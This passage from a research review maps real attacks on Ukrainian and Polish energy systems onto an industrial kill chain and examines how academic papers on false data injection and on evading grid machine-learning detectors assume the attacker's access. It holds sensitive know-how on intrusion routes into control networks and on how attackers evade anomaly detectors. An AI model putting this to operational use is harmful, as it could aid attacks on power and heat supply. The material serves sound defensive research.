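In December 2016 intruders attacked Ukrainian substations with Industroyer, malware written for the protocols that grid equipment uses. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *2016 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023), they moved from the business network into the control network with valid accounts, using remote connections and machines attached to both networks. The page does not show how they first entered the business network. It lists the whole campaign under December 2016, but Presekal, Stefanov and colleagues write that the attackers took several months to reach their objectives (*Advanced Persistent Threat Kill Chain for Cyber-Physical Power Systems*, 2024).

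The 2016 attack had less effect than the 2015 attack, although its malware was more sophisticated. Presekal and colleagues attribute this to the attackers' limited knowledge of how power systems work, which allowed the operator to restore the system immediately. Their explanation fits Assante and Lee's view that the hard part of Stage 2 is producing a predictable physical effect.

*Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the security company Mandiant's investigation of an October 2022 outage at an unnamed Ukrainian organisation. The investigators found signs of the intruders from June 2022 but could not establish how they first got in. The intruders reached the OT network through a machine that hosted the SCADA system, and may have had access to that system for up to three months. On 10 October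 they used the SCADA system's own software to send commands to substations.

One of the attackers' files is dated 23 September, which suggests that they developed the attack in about two months and then waited more than two weeks to use it. The outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes, but Mandiant lacked the evidence to say whether the two were linked.

Investigators never recovered the commands, which Proska and colleagues describe as "probably commands to open circuit breakers". MITRE ATT&CK's *2022 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2024) records unauthorised commands to substation devices without the "probably". A coder who used only MITRE's page would therefore mark execution as established, although the investigators had inferred it.

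### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025 attackers struck several Polish energy sites. Their entry routes and the outcomes differed between sites, so the mapping treats the incident as three attacks: one on wind and solar farms, one on a large combined heat and power plant, and one on a smaller plant.

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from Poland's national computer emergency response team, covers the first two. At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers entered through internet-facing devices that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. They then damaged the RTUs and other control equipment. Grid operators lost communication with the farms, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska says that losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

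The attackers reset the gateways on the day of the attack, which destroyed most of the logs, so CERT Polska could only suggest how they had gained control of the devices. Some of the devices had previously had serious vulnerabilities, and companies in the sector often reuse passwords across sites. The corrupted RTU software carried a version number that none of the farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained the original elsewhere and corrupted it in advance.

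The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders were in its network from March 2025, stole passwords and internal information, and took a particular interest in machines with "scada" in their names. In December someone tried to wipe the plant's computers, but security software blocked the attempt. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attacker was behind the spring and winter activity. Its account contains no evidence of an attack on the plant's physical process.

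The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders from a wind farm to the plant's OT network through a private mobile network that the regional grid operator uses to communicate with remote sites. They explored the plant's network from 18 December and connected to three controllers on 25 December. On 29 December they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff restored the equipment quickly, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

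That private mobile network also carries measurements from wind farms to the grid operator, so the intruders had reached a position close to the one that many papers on false data injection assume. CERT Polska reports that the intruders used the network to reach another company's plant, but it reports no falsified measurements.

Investigators still do not know how the intruders got the password for the wind farm's mobile router or exactly what they did to the controllers on Christmas Day. The plant's staff deleted the controllers' logs when they restored the equipment. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the reconstruction depended on a single router, whose older software kept its event log through a factory reset.

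### The comparison row

The table shows the codes for all six attacks. When a cell covers several steps, it shows the weakest code among the steps the attack needed, as with the academic papers.

| | Ukraine 2015 | Ukraine 2016 | Ukraine 2022 | Polish wind and solar farms | Large Polish plant | Smaller Polish plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside | Over 6 months | Unclear | Over 3 months | At least 3 weeks | About 9 months, perhaps two intruders | 11 days |
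| **Stage 1** | | | | | | |
| Planning | Inferred: close coordination | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: one scan began at the SCADA system |
| Preparation | Established: infected documents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown: means of taking over gateways | Unknown: source of first logins | Unknown: source of router password |
| Intrusion | Established: email | Unknown | Unknown | Established: internet-facing gateway | Established: remote-access accounts | Established: wind farm's gateway |
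| Management and enablement | Established: contact with outside servers | Established: backdoor | Established: contact with outside server | Established: remote control of some computers | Established: relay on a workstation | Inferred: relay through mobile network |
| Sustainment to execution | Inferred: search for field devices | Established: movement into control network | Established: access to SCADA host | Inferred: access to all parts of site network | Established: theft of passwords and data | Established: scans of plant network |
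| **Stage 2** | | | | | | |
| Develop | Inferred: custom device software | Inferred: purpose-built malware | Inferred: date on a file | Inferred: corrupted RTU software | None documented | Inferred: earlier contact with controllers |
| Test | Inferred: smooth execution | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None documented | Unknown |
| Deliver | Established: operators' workstations | Established: malware copied into control network | Established: files on SCADA machine | Established: logins to RTUs | None documented | Established: connections to controllers |
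| Install or modify | Established: wiping software | Established: malware starts with the computer | Not needed: SCADA system's own software | Established: damaged RTU software | None documented | Established: controllers locked with passwords |
| Execute | Established: breakers opened | Established: substations disrupted | Inferred: commands not recovered | Established: communication lost | None documented | Established: turbine stopped |

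Investigators established 14 of the 30 Stage 1 cells and inferred 5, which leaves 11 unknown. In the academic papers, 19 of the 20 Stage 1 cells were assumed. Nine of the 11 unknown cells concern planning and preparation, which happen mostly before the attacker touches the utility's systems. For all six attacks, the reports give some evidence of how the intruder gained further access after the first foothold. A researcher who wants to support the assumption that an attacker is already inside a utility can therefore find evidence for the later part of Stage 1 much more easily than for its beginning.

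Development is inferred in all five attacks that reached Stage 2, and there is no direct evidence of testing in any of them. Assante and Lee predicted this when they wrote that attackers would develop and test on their own computers. An academic simulation of these two steps can therefore describe work that incident reports rarely cover.

The columns vary in reliability. The 2016 column rests mainly on MITRE's summary, so "unknown" there may mean only that the summary omits a detail. The columns are also not independent. The smaller Polish plant and the wind farms share a point of entry, and MITRE attributes all three Ukrainian attacks to one group, Sandworm, which Proska and colleagues link to Russian military intelligence.

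It is less clear who carried out the Polish attacks. The security company ESET blamed Sandworm with medium confidence, but CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers matched those of a different Russian group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia's Sandworm*. The Record reports that the attacks disclosed in January were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026. The table describes the work of a few well-resourced groups, and a criminal or a disgruntled employee might take quite different steps.

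Published mappings of the same incident can also disagree. The ATT&CK table in CERT Polska's January report lists the corrupted RTU software under two techniques, System Firmware and Module Firmware, but gives the second the identifier for Change Credential. MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026) lists only the first. That page also covers only one heat and power plant, because it was last modified on 31 July 2026 and CERT Polska published its findings on a second, smaller plant in August. The attack on the smaller plant was the only one of the Polish attacks that stopped a physical process, and a mapping based on the page alone would omit it.

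### The 2015 outage was not a false data injection attack

The two ATT&CK entries that best fit false data injection are false measurements and Manipulation of View. MITRE lists neither on its pages for the four campaigns, but some academic papers still cite these campaigns as examples of false data injection.

Briland and Bouquet (2021), in *A Language for Modelling False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things*, present a way to generate altered data for testing connected devices. In their introduction, they attribute the 2015 outage in Ukraine to a false data injection attack on the country's grid and give it as an example of the "total power blackouts" that such attacks can cause.

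According to Lee and colleagues, the attackers caused the outage by opening breakers from the operators' own screens, so the false messages were commands rather than measurements. Lee and colleagues rate the outage's effect on the Ukrainian power system as low because it affected a small share of customers for a few hours.

Mapping the attack step by step shows that "false measurements" in the execution row is an error, because no sentence in MITRE ATT&CK's *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023) or Lee and colleagues' report supports it. MITRE's page lists unauthorised commands and Manipulation of Control. It also lists blocked measurements, because the attackers disabled communication devices, but blocking a reading is different from falsifying it.

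The distinction affects which defences would have helped. False data injection changes the readings but not the grid. In 2015 the attackers changed the grid, and any meters that could still communicate would have reported the change correctly, so a residual test or a learned detector of false data would have found no false readings. Lee and colleagues recommend measures such as stronger authentication for remote access and limits on which breakers one workstation can operate.

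Papers on false data can still cite the 2015 attack for part of their threat model. In that attack, intruders moved from a business network to an operator's workstation, which would support coding that route as "argued". The intruders might also have been able to alter readings, but the attack provides no evidence that they did, so the write set would remain "assumed".

Lee and colleagues also correct early reports that blamed the outage on two pieces of malware, BlackEnergy 3 and KillDisk. Neither contained the components needed to cause an outage. The attackers used BlackEnergy 3 to get into the business networks, which belongs to Stage 1 of the kill chain, and KillDisk to slow the recovery, which belongs to Stage 2. Mapping them this way makes it harder to mistake either for the cause.

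The public record probably undercounts false data attacks, which most of the academic papers study, so their absence from these six cases does not prove that they never happen. An intruder who opens breakers causes an obvious outage, while a successful false data attack leaves operators with readings that look normal. Briland and Bouquet also point out that data from real attacks are usually either confidential or never detected.

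### Which intrusions become public

Very few destructive attacks on grids are public. The four campaigns here are among the ten industrial campaigns in MITRE's October 2026 catalogue. SecurityWeek reports that after the Polish attacks, the head of CERT Polska said he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country. With so few cases, one new investigation can change our understanding of these attacks, as the report on the smaller Polish plant did.

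That attack almost went unrecorded. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant first blamed the shutdown on their error and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of other attacks on the same day. Poland's prime minister had said in January that the attackers hit two heat and power plants, according to The Hacker News (2026), but details of the second emerged only in August. The Record contrasts CERT Polska's call for companies to report unexplained failures with the EU's NIS2 security law, which requires less.

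Failed intrusions sometimes become public. CyOTE's *Industroyer2 and Wiper Malware Targeting Ukrainian Energy Provider 2022* (2025) describes an attempt to cause a blackout in April 2022, six months before the outage that Mandiant investigated. But a utility that removes an intruder from its business network has little reason to announce it. The 2015 phishing campaign gave the attackers access to many Ukrainian organisations, but only three are known to have lost control of their breakers. Nobody has published the number of intrusions that stopped at each stage, so these cases cannot show how likely an intruder is to get from Stage 1 to Stage 2.

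Security companies know of incidents that the public does not. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* mentions that the company had already responded to incidents at individual renewable and distributed generation sites. Miller, Staves and colleagues (2021), in *Looking Back to Look Forward*, warn that commercial reports exist mainly to advertise a product and may leave out attacks that do not serve that purpose. Dragos uses the same page to offer its intelligence brief on the Polish attack for download, and Mandiant offers its consulting services in its report on the 2022 outage.

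Commercial interest affects which incidents get a detailed report, because a new technique or a famous attacker makes better publicity than a routine break-in. It does not make these reports wrong. Mandiant had access to the victim's systems and stated what it could not recover.

Miller and colleagues' survey shows a similar effect without any commercial motive. They chose its 43 attacks on industrial systems since 1988 for the quality of the public information. This makes sense for a study that needs details, but it excludes cases in which investigators found little. The six attacks in the table have the same bias, because an incident without a substantial report could not have filled a column. Investigators can probably establish a smaller share of the steps across all grid intrusions than in these six.

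## Which stages academic attack papers cover

Four papers and six incidents are too few to show which stages of an attack researchers usually study. The largest available count appears to come from López-Morales and colleagues' survey of research on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run machinery. They assign a technique to every attack they cover. None of their categories concerns machine learning, so their results apply only partly to papers on machine learning in the grid.

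### How the survey chose and sorted its papers

López-Morales and colleagues searched seven academic libraries, including IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library, and three sources of material published elsewhere, such as white papers and conference talks. Their search terms named a kind of system ("plc", "scada", "industrial control system") or a security topic ("attack", "threat", "vulnerability", "defense"). A paper had to meet three conditions:

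- It contains the term "PLC" or "programmable logic controller".
- It proposes an attack or a defence.
- It tests the proposal in an experiment with at least one PLC.

The 133 papers, found through a search and by following references, date from 2007 to 2023 and contain 119 attack methods.

These conditions bias the sample towards Stage 2 before anyone assigns a technique. A researcher who studies how intruders get into an office network, or move between its computers, has no reason to experiment on a controller, so the survey excludes that work however much of it exists.

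MITRE ATT&CK for ICS includes only techniques from real attacks, so it did not suit the survey. For example, its entry on altered firmware (a device's built-in software) cited Triton, malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, but none of the academic research on firmware. López-Morales and colleagues therefore built a larger matrix from ATT&CK for ICS and the combined matrix that Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues had described. They added six techniques, including one for hidden channels, based on an attack in which malware on a controller sends out data through the noise of a motor.

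The extended matrix has 14 tactics, which are MITRE's current 12 plus Credential Access and Exfiltration. It has no column for research before entry or for building tools, so the survey cannot show how often papers cover either one.

### Where the attacks cluster

López-Morales and colleagues report that most of the attack methods fall under five tactics: Impair Process Control, Inhibit Response Function, Exfiltration, Collection and Persistence. They write that five others "have not been investigated": Command and Control, Lateral Movement, Evasion, Credential Access and Initial Access.

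The table below is a recount of these ten tactics from the survey's summary tables, which list one technique per method. Some techniques belong to several tactics, so the rows do not add up to 119. Assigning techniques to tactics also takes some judgement, so the counts may differ slightly from the survey's own chart.

| Tactic | Methods | Techniques counted |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 30 | Changed program or control logic (15), firmware (6), changed authentication (5), built-in passwords (4) |
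| Inhibit Response Function | 28 | Denial of service (7), restart or shutdown (6), changed control logic (6), firmware (5), others (4) |
| Collection | 21 | Adversary-in-the-Middle (15), data from the device (5), wireless sniffing (1) |
| Impair Process Control | 15 | Changed control logic (6), others (9) |
| Evasion | 12 | Changed authentication (5), changed operating mode (4), false measurements (2), process injection (1) |
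| Exfiltration | 11 | Side channels (10), industrial protocol (1) |
| Credential Access | 9 | Changed authentication (5), password guessing or resetting (3), software flaw (1) |
| Lateral Movement | 7 | Built-in passwords (4), program download (2), tool transfer (1) |
| Initial Access | 2 | Supply chain compromise (2) |
| Command and Control | 2 | Connection proxy (1), fallback channel (1) |

"Have not been investigated" is too strong for some of these tactics. Evasion has about as many methods as Exfiltration, which the survey lists as well studied. But Initial Access and Command and Control are rare, with two methods each. Both Initial Access methods concern the supply chain, and neither involves an infected email or a remote-access account, which investigators established as entry routes in Ukraine and Poland.

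The survey also undercounts some techniques because it assigns only one to each attack. Two attacks by Yoo and Ahmed get malicious control logic past intrusion detection systems, but the survey counts them only as changes to control logic, not as Evasion. It counts PLC-Blaster, a worm that lives in a controller's memory and spreads from one machine to the next, under Change Operating Mode rather than Lateral Movement. The figures for Evasion and Lateral Movement are therefore better read as minimums.

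López-Morales and colleagues suggest that researchers avoid the rarely studied tactics because their techniques are too specific. Some Command and Control techniques, for example, depend on particular network ports and protocols. This might explain the lack of work on that tactic, but it is less convincing for Initial Access, which includes general methods such as using a remote-access service. The survey's inclusion rules offer a simpler explanation, since the ordinary routes into a company do not involve a PLC.

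The rules also affect what the gaps mean for utilities. Defenders of business networks have long studied techniques used early in an attack, such as phishing, stolen passwords and movement between computers, so a gap in PLC research does not show that utilities lack defences against them. The headline of Communications of the ACM's *Security Research Gaps Leave Critical Infrastructure Open to Cyberattack* links research gaps directly to exposure, but that link is weak for the early stages.

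### Why persistence ranks so high

Persistence is at the top of the table even though most attack papers explain little about keeping access. This follows from MITRE's definition of the tactic as trying to maintain a foothold in the ICS environment. A changed controller program meets that definition because it stays on the device and keeps running until someone replaces it.

Fifteen of the 30 Persistence methods change a controller's program or control logic. Three of those are denial-of-service attacks, which aim to stop the controller from working and hardly give an attacker a foothold. Another six methods concern the controller's firmware.

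An intruder who stays inside a utility's network for months needs logins that keep working, a channel for instructions and a way to avoid the staff's attention. The intruders behind the 2015 outage in Ukraine managed this for more than six months. A laboratory experiment that loads a new program onto a controller tests none of these things, and the survey's tables do not record how long an attacker stayed.

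The kill chain puts changing a controller's program to affect the process in the "install or modify" step of Stage 2, and keeping access to the network in the last two phases of Stage 1. Mapping the 30 methods onto the kill chain would therefore move many of them into Stage 2, and far fewer would count as persistence in the everyday sense of keeping access.

Ten of the 11 exfiltration methods use side channels, which are signals that a device gives off unintentionally, such as sound, light or small differences in timing. The other sends a controller's variables out through an industrial protocol. None copies engineering files out of a business network, the kind of theft that Assante and Lee expect before Stage 2.

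### Where the attacks begin and what the attacker knows

The survey's tables give an access level, the attacker's starting position, for 118 methods, one fewer than the stated total:

| Access level | Attacker's starting position | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Can reach the PLC through an internet-compatible protocol | 68 |
| 1 | On the local supervisory network | 29 |
| 2 | On the network between the PLC and its sensors and actuators | 6 |
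| 3 | Physically at the PLC | 15 |

López-Morales and colleagues explain that the connection for the 68 Level 0 attacks usually runs over a private network between a SCADA computer and a PLC, so most attackers on the internet couldn't reach the PLC directly. But they also searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found more than 6,500 publicly reachable PLCs in September 2023.

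An attacker who targets one of those exposed PLCs can skip most of Stage 1, so the intrusion would be coded "not needed". If the PLC is on a private network and the paper does not explain how the attacker got in, the intrusion would be coded "assumed", although both attacks are at level 0.

The survey also found that 97 of the 119 methods (82 per cent) require the attacker to know nothing about the plant. López-Morales and colleagues infer from this that attackers may be able to launch serious attacks on power grids and other plants without reconnaissance.

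Their own ratings make this less alarming, because severe attacks more often require knowledge of the plant. They call an attack severe if it lets the attacker secretly control the physical process. Of the 20 severe attacks in their tables, 12 require partial or extensive knowledge of the plant, compared with only 10 of the other 99. This matches Assante and Lee's scale, which treats manipulating a system in a planned way as harder than stopping it.

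An attack that needs no knowledge of the plant can still need other information. The survey's example of such an attack is a flooding attack that requires only the PLC's network address. On a private network, someone has to find that address first, and the attack's rating doesn't include that work.

### How far the pattern applies to grid papers

Most papers on false data injection would have failed the survey's third condition, because their experiments contain no controller. Liu and colleagues' original paper and three of the four papers mapped earlier used simulated grids, while the fourth used RTUs. López-Morales and colleagues themselves note that transmission systems and substations use RTUs and IEDs more commonly than PLCs, and they call for more research on those devices.

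A sample of false data injection papers would probably show a different mix of tactics too. Nearly every attack would come under MITRE's entry for false measurements, which covers only two of the survey's methods, both requiring physical access to the controller. Evasion would also be common, because attackers choose changes of the form Hc to pass the residual test. Persistence would probably be much less common, since falsifying a measurement does not require changing a controller's program.

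Papers on grid machine-learning models often involve building tools too, such as a copy of a utility's detector. The survey's matrix has no column for building tools, so it would omit one of these papers' main contributions.

The PLC survey's finding that few papers cover Initial Access is the one most likely to hold for grid attack papers too, though the survey cannot confirm this. Researchers tend to start from the part of the system they know best. A PLC specialist starts with a connection to the controller, and a state estimation specialist starts with the ability to change some readings. Neither covers the intrusion needed to get that access.

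### What surveys of grid attacks count

It is unclear whether anyone has published a count by attack stage of grid papers or of papers on adversarial examples. Surveys of grid security count papers by other categories. In *Security Aspects of Internet of Things aided Smart Grids*, Sakhnini, Karimipour and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,722 journal articles published between January 2010 and May 2019 and counted how many studied each type of attack.

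The type of an attack does not determine its stage. A count of spoofing papers, for example, includes those on faking a network address to get past security systems, which Sakhnini and colleagues describe as typically the first stage of a complex intrusion. It also includes those on broadcasting false GPS signals, which an attacker could do from outside the utility's network.

Even the total of 1,722 is doubtful as a count of grid papers. The printed search query joins "Smart Grid" to "Cyber Security" with AND, then adds "Cyber Attack", "Attack Detection" and other phrases with OR. Without brackets, a database could return any article that mentions attack detection, whether or not it concerns a grid. Sakhnini and colleagues planned to remove irrelevant articles by reading abstracts, but their figures don't show any such removals. The search returned 2,314 results, and removing the 25.6 per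 cent that were duplicates leaves 1,722.

Reda and colleagues focus on false data injection and come closer to addressing how attackers gain access. They sort the literature by how the attacker constructs the attack, what it targets and what harm it causes. They also compare their survey with nine earlier ones, using a checklist that includes whether each survey covers attackers with complete information and attackers with partial information, but not whether it covers how the attacker got in.

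These papers do include access in their mathematics, as a limit on the number of meters an attacker can alter. Reda and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to alter only a few meters, say k of them, because the others are secure or physically out of reach. Researchers call this a sparse attack. The limit makes the model more realistic, but it doesn't represent how the attacker reached those meters.

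The survey also divides attacks by what the attacker knows. Some attackers know the grid's layout, while others mount a "blind attack", using data to work out which changes to make. A blind attack still requires someone to collect suitable data. In the kill chain, stealing grid diagrams and recording measurements both belong to the last phase of Stage 1, so a blind attack replaces one early requirement with another.

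### What a small random sample could prove

A useful count of stages does not require reading thousands of papers. Suppose someone draws 30 grid attack papers at random and finds that none demonstrates lateral movement. Let p be the true share of all such papers that do demonstrate it. The chance that one randomly chosen paper does not is 1 − p, so the chance that all 30 do not is

(1 − p)³⁰.

If p were 10 per cent, this chance would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Finding none would then be an unlikely result, so a share of 10 per cent or more is hard to believe. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to exactly 5 per cent. For n papers, that is

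p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which gives 9.5 per cent for n = 30. A convenient approximation for larger samples is 3/n, or 10 per cent here. The table also shows the bound when one paper in the sample does demonstrate the step.

| Papers in the sample | Upper bound if none demonstrates the step | Upper bound if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
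| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |

The first row shows that four papers could establish little, even if they had been drawn at random. Thirty papers without an example would be enough to reject a claim that a fifth of the literature demonstrates lateral movement, but not to show that grid papers cover it less often than PLC papers do. In the recount of the PLC survey, 7 of 119 methods, or 5.9 per cent, come under Lateral Movement. If the share among grid papers were the same, a sample of 30 would still contain no examples about 16 per cent of the time. The sample would need 50 papers to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

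The calculation assumes that papers are drawn at random from a clearly defined list. Choosing the most-cited papers would bias the count, because older papers have had more time to collect citations and may describe different attacks from newer ones. López-Morales and colleagues discuss the two most-cited papers in each category, which is a sensible way to choose illustrations.

Coding mistakes weaken the bound. If coders recognise only 80 per cent of the papers that demonstrate lateral movement, finding none in 30 limits the true share to about 12 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. Having two people code each paper helps keep this error small.

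Papers that do not belong in the comparison also weaken it. If 10 of the 30 are not about grids, as could easily happen with a list like Sakhnini and colleagues', only 20 remain and the bound rises to 14 per cent. The same happens if the question is how often papers demonstrate lateral movement when the attack requires it, and 10 of the attacks do not. A study should therefore draw extra papers and report how many fall into each group.

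Recoding the PLC papers would be an easier first step. López-Morales and colleagues have published their dataset and matrix as reusable spreadsheets. Coders could sample 30 of the attack methods, list every technique each one uses and apply the five coverage codes. That would show how many techniques are missed by recording only one per attack, and would test the coding method before anyone applied it to grid papers.

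## How missing stages change results for grid machine-learning models

When researchers skip a stage of the intrusion, they still have to assume what access, data or tools the attacker would have gained from it, and that assumption affects the result. The table shows this for four commonly skipped stages.

| Skipped stage | What it determines | What the experiment sets instead | Most generous setting |
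|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Which data source the attacker can reach | The inputs the attacker can read or change | All inputs |
| Persistence | How long the attacker can collect data | The number of samples for training a substitute model | As many as the training needs |
| Lateral movement | How many devices or servers the attacker controls | The size of the write set | Every channel |
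| Tool development | Whether the attack works outside a simulation | Timing, message format and error in the false values | Instant, exact changes |

Attack studies often assume conditions that favor the attacker. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve earlier attack studies that assume a sensor at every bus. Six of them also let the attacker alter every reading.

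### How much each stage can matter

The attacker's entry point can decide whether a defence works. For the ROAM defence, Haider and colleagues assume that attacks can happen before or after the concentrator shuffles the sensor labels. An attacker who changes a reading before the shuffle would still seem to hit the intended sensor, because the control centre later restores the order. An attacker who acts after the shuffle has to guess which sensor each reading belongs to. Averaging results over both positions would hide this difference.

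Persistence determines how much data the attacker can collect. *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (Higgins, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) simulates an attacker who reads every meter on a 14-bus grid and uses the readings to work out the grid's layout and line properties. The attacker needs about 200 sets of readings, which take three to four hours to collect at one set a minute. Higgins and colleagues call this time almost negligible compared with the time needed to break in, and conclude that earlier papers were justified in assuming full knowledge of the grid.

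They have a point about learning the grid's equations, at least in the DC model. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has more sets of readings than there are measured branches (lines and transformers). For a 300-bus test grid with 411 branches, the attacker would therefore need at least 412 sets, which would take about seven hours to collect at the same rate.

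Copying a detector can take much longer. Ren and colleagues had 48,000 training samples for each grid. That is 33 days of records at one sample a minute, or more than five months at one every five minutes, a typical interval between state estimates. In the Ukrainian and Polish intrusions, the attackers' known stays ranged from 11 days to about nine months, so some of them would have had too little time.

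Attacks are less effective when the attacker has less data. When Xiao and Weng cut the attacker's history from 1,440 sets of readings to 144, every method they tested got past the bad-data check less often. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) describes its own data-rich attacker as a worst case for this reason. According to the paper, attacks should be weaker if the attacker has fewer samples, reads only some meters or relies on data that no longer match the grid.

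A longer stay in the network does not solve every problem for an attacker. Li and colleagues conclude that, under the full AC equations, it is almost impossible to work out from readings alone which branches form loops. Their more accurate AC attack therefore also uses the grid's layout, which the attacker must steal or find in public sources. Higgins and colleagues succeeded on a 14-bus grid, but their result may not hold on a large one.

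Lateral movement determines which meters an attacker can write to. On a 14-bus grid, Xiao and Weng found that attacks passed the bad-data check slightly less often with fewer writable meters, until the number fell below a minimum and the success rate dropped sharply. Near that threshold, access to a few extra meters could decide whether an attack works.

Tool development includes testing, which Higgins and colleagues' results show can help an attacker avoid alarms. When their attacker did not test beforehand, about 20 per cent of the false readings exceeded the operator's alarm level, compared with an expected 1 per cent. The attacker then tested each planned change against the learned model of the grid and did not make the change if it was likely to fail. With this check, the operator's residual stayed below the alarm level in the reported run.

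Simulations also tend to leave out message formats. In Islam and colleagues' set-up, every monitored bus has both an RTU and a PMU, and both report the bus voltage. The simulated attacker only has to add numbers to a list, whereas a real attack tool would have to make matching changes to two kinds of message that travel by different routes.

### An attack at four levels of sensor access

Islam and colleagues distinguish three access models. In the first two, every bus has a sensor, and the attacker alters all the readings in the first model but only some in the second. The third, which they consider the most realistic, has sensors at selected buses and an attacker who controls some or all of them.

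The tests of the third model used a 300-bus grid with sensors at 87 buses and gave the attacker those at 9, 26, 52 or all 87. The attack uses a physics-constrained generative adversarial network (PCGAN). One neural network produces false readings while a second learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to make them more realistic. A penalty also keeps the readings close to relationships between power and voltage that the attacker has learned from past data. The attacker knows neither the grid's layout nor the detectors.

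The researchers compared PCGAN with seven other attacks, using ten learned detectors set to raise false alarms about 5 per cent of the time. One of the seven, the "general attack", shifts each reading by a random amount scaled to its historical range. The table shows the results for PCGAN and the general attack against two of the detectors, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences).

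| | 9 sensors | 26 sensors | 52 sensors | 87 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGAN attacks missed, average of ten detectors | 82% | 88% | 89% | 78% |
| PCGAN's error in estimated loads, as a share of total load | 16% | 20% | 23% | 31% |
| General attacks missed by the random forest | 79% | 39% | 2% | 1% |
| General attacks missed by the LSTM | 69% | 23% | 8% | 8% |

More access can make an attack easier to detect. The general attack becomes much easier to catch as the attacker changes more readings, and PCGAN is easiest to catch when the attacker controls every sensor. However, PCGAN's effect on the estimated loads keeps growing as the attacker controls more sensors. With only nine sensors, it causes about half the error that it causes with all 87, so it can still do harm with a small write set.

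The load errors are large at individual buses but nearly cancel across the grid. They average 4.1 GW in total, yet the resulting errors in planned generation average only about 15 MW in each direction. Islam and colleagues did not simulate what operators would do with the false estimates, so the physical damage remains unknown.

The experiment varies the number of sensors the attacker can access but not the attacker's persistence. Training used 70 per cent of a year of hourly data, or roughly eight months of readings from the compromised sensors. Each extra sensor gives the attacker more readings to learn from and more readings to change, so the results cannot show whether an attacker would gain more from reading additional sensors or from writing to them.

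### Access budgets for wide-area control

A second paper led by Haider, *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026), studies controllers that use PMU readings to damp slow oscillations between regions of a grid. The attacker alters readings to push frequency and voltage as far from normal as possible. An "accessibility budget" caps the number of controllers whose readings the attacker can change, and all other readings stay fixed.

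On a 39-bus grid, the researchers measured how quickly the attacker could push the frequency 0.5 Hz away from its normal 60 Hz, enough to trigger protective relays. Each time step was one sixtieth of a second.

| Control systems whose readings the attacker can change | Time to a 0.5 Hz deviation |
|---|---|
| Automatic generation control | More than 800 steps (13 seconds) |
| Generation and voltage control | About 500 steps (8 seconds) |
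| Generation, voltage and wide-area control | Within 380 steps (6 seconds) |

Wide-area access more than halves the time because one false signal affects generators in several regions. With that access, the attack raised the total deviation in frequency and voltage to 3.3 times its level in normal operation on the 39-bus grid and 8.1 times on a 118-bus grid.

Replacing fixed alarm limits with learned ones reduced this total by 15.5 to 55 per cent. According to the abstract, learned limits prevent over-frequency relay trips in every configuration, but the detailed results contradict this. The frequency still reached 60.5 Hz every time, only 5 to 10 seconds later than with fixed limits.

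The experiment's timing assumptions favour the attacker. Calculating an attack took between about 50 and 510 seconds, but the attack lasts at most 20 seconds. The calculation covers the whole period, including a sudden 800 MW increase in load, so a real attacker would have to know about the increase in advance. A faster method might remove that need, but the experiment did not test one. The model also leaves out communication delays.

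Stating an accessibility budget is better than leaving the attacker's access unstated, because readers can see what the attacker controls and compare different limits. However, the budget is only a count of controllers and does not reflect how hard each one is to reach. The count also needs care, because for the 118-bus grid the text gives 10 generation controllers and 9 wide-area generators, but a results table gives 11 and 19.

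### Direct edits and physically consistent changes

Hoque and colleagues tested a detector against direct edits to its inputs and against changes of the form Hc, which fit the DC model of the grid. The direct edits could move each input by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. Their effect depended heavily on the attacker's access to the detector and its inputs, as the macro-F1 scores below show. The detector's macro-F1 score was 0.96 before any attack.

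| What the attacker can do | Score | Score after training on attacked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Query the detector and search at random | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Design edits on a substitute detector, without queries | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Query the detector and adapt edits to its responses | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Do the same and also edit network-traffic inputs | 0.34 | 0.55 |

A paper that reports only the last row assumes that the attacker can access the detector and control traffic statistics. An attacker who can change a meter's readings cannot necessarily do either.

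The physically consistent attack left a different detector with a score of 0.33. This score can't be compared directly with the 0.34 in the table, which came from a detector that sorted directly edited inputs into six classes, where random guessing would score about 0.17. The detector facing the physically consistent attack had only two classes, with equal numbers of normal and attacked cases in the full dataset. In a balanced two-class test, a detector that called everything normal would score 0.33, so the attack must have hidden nearly every attacked case.

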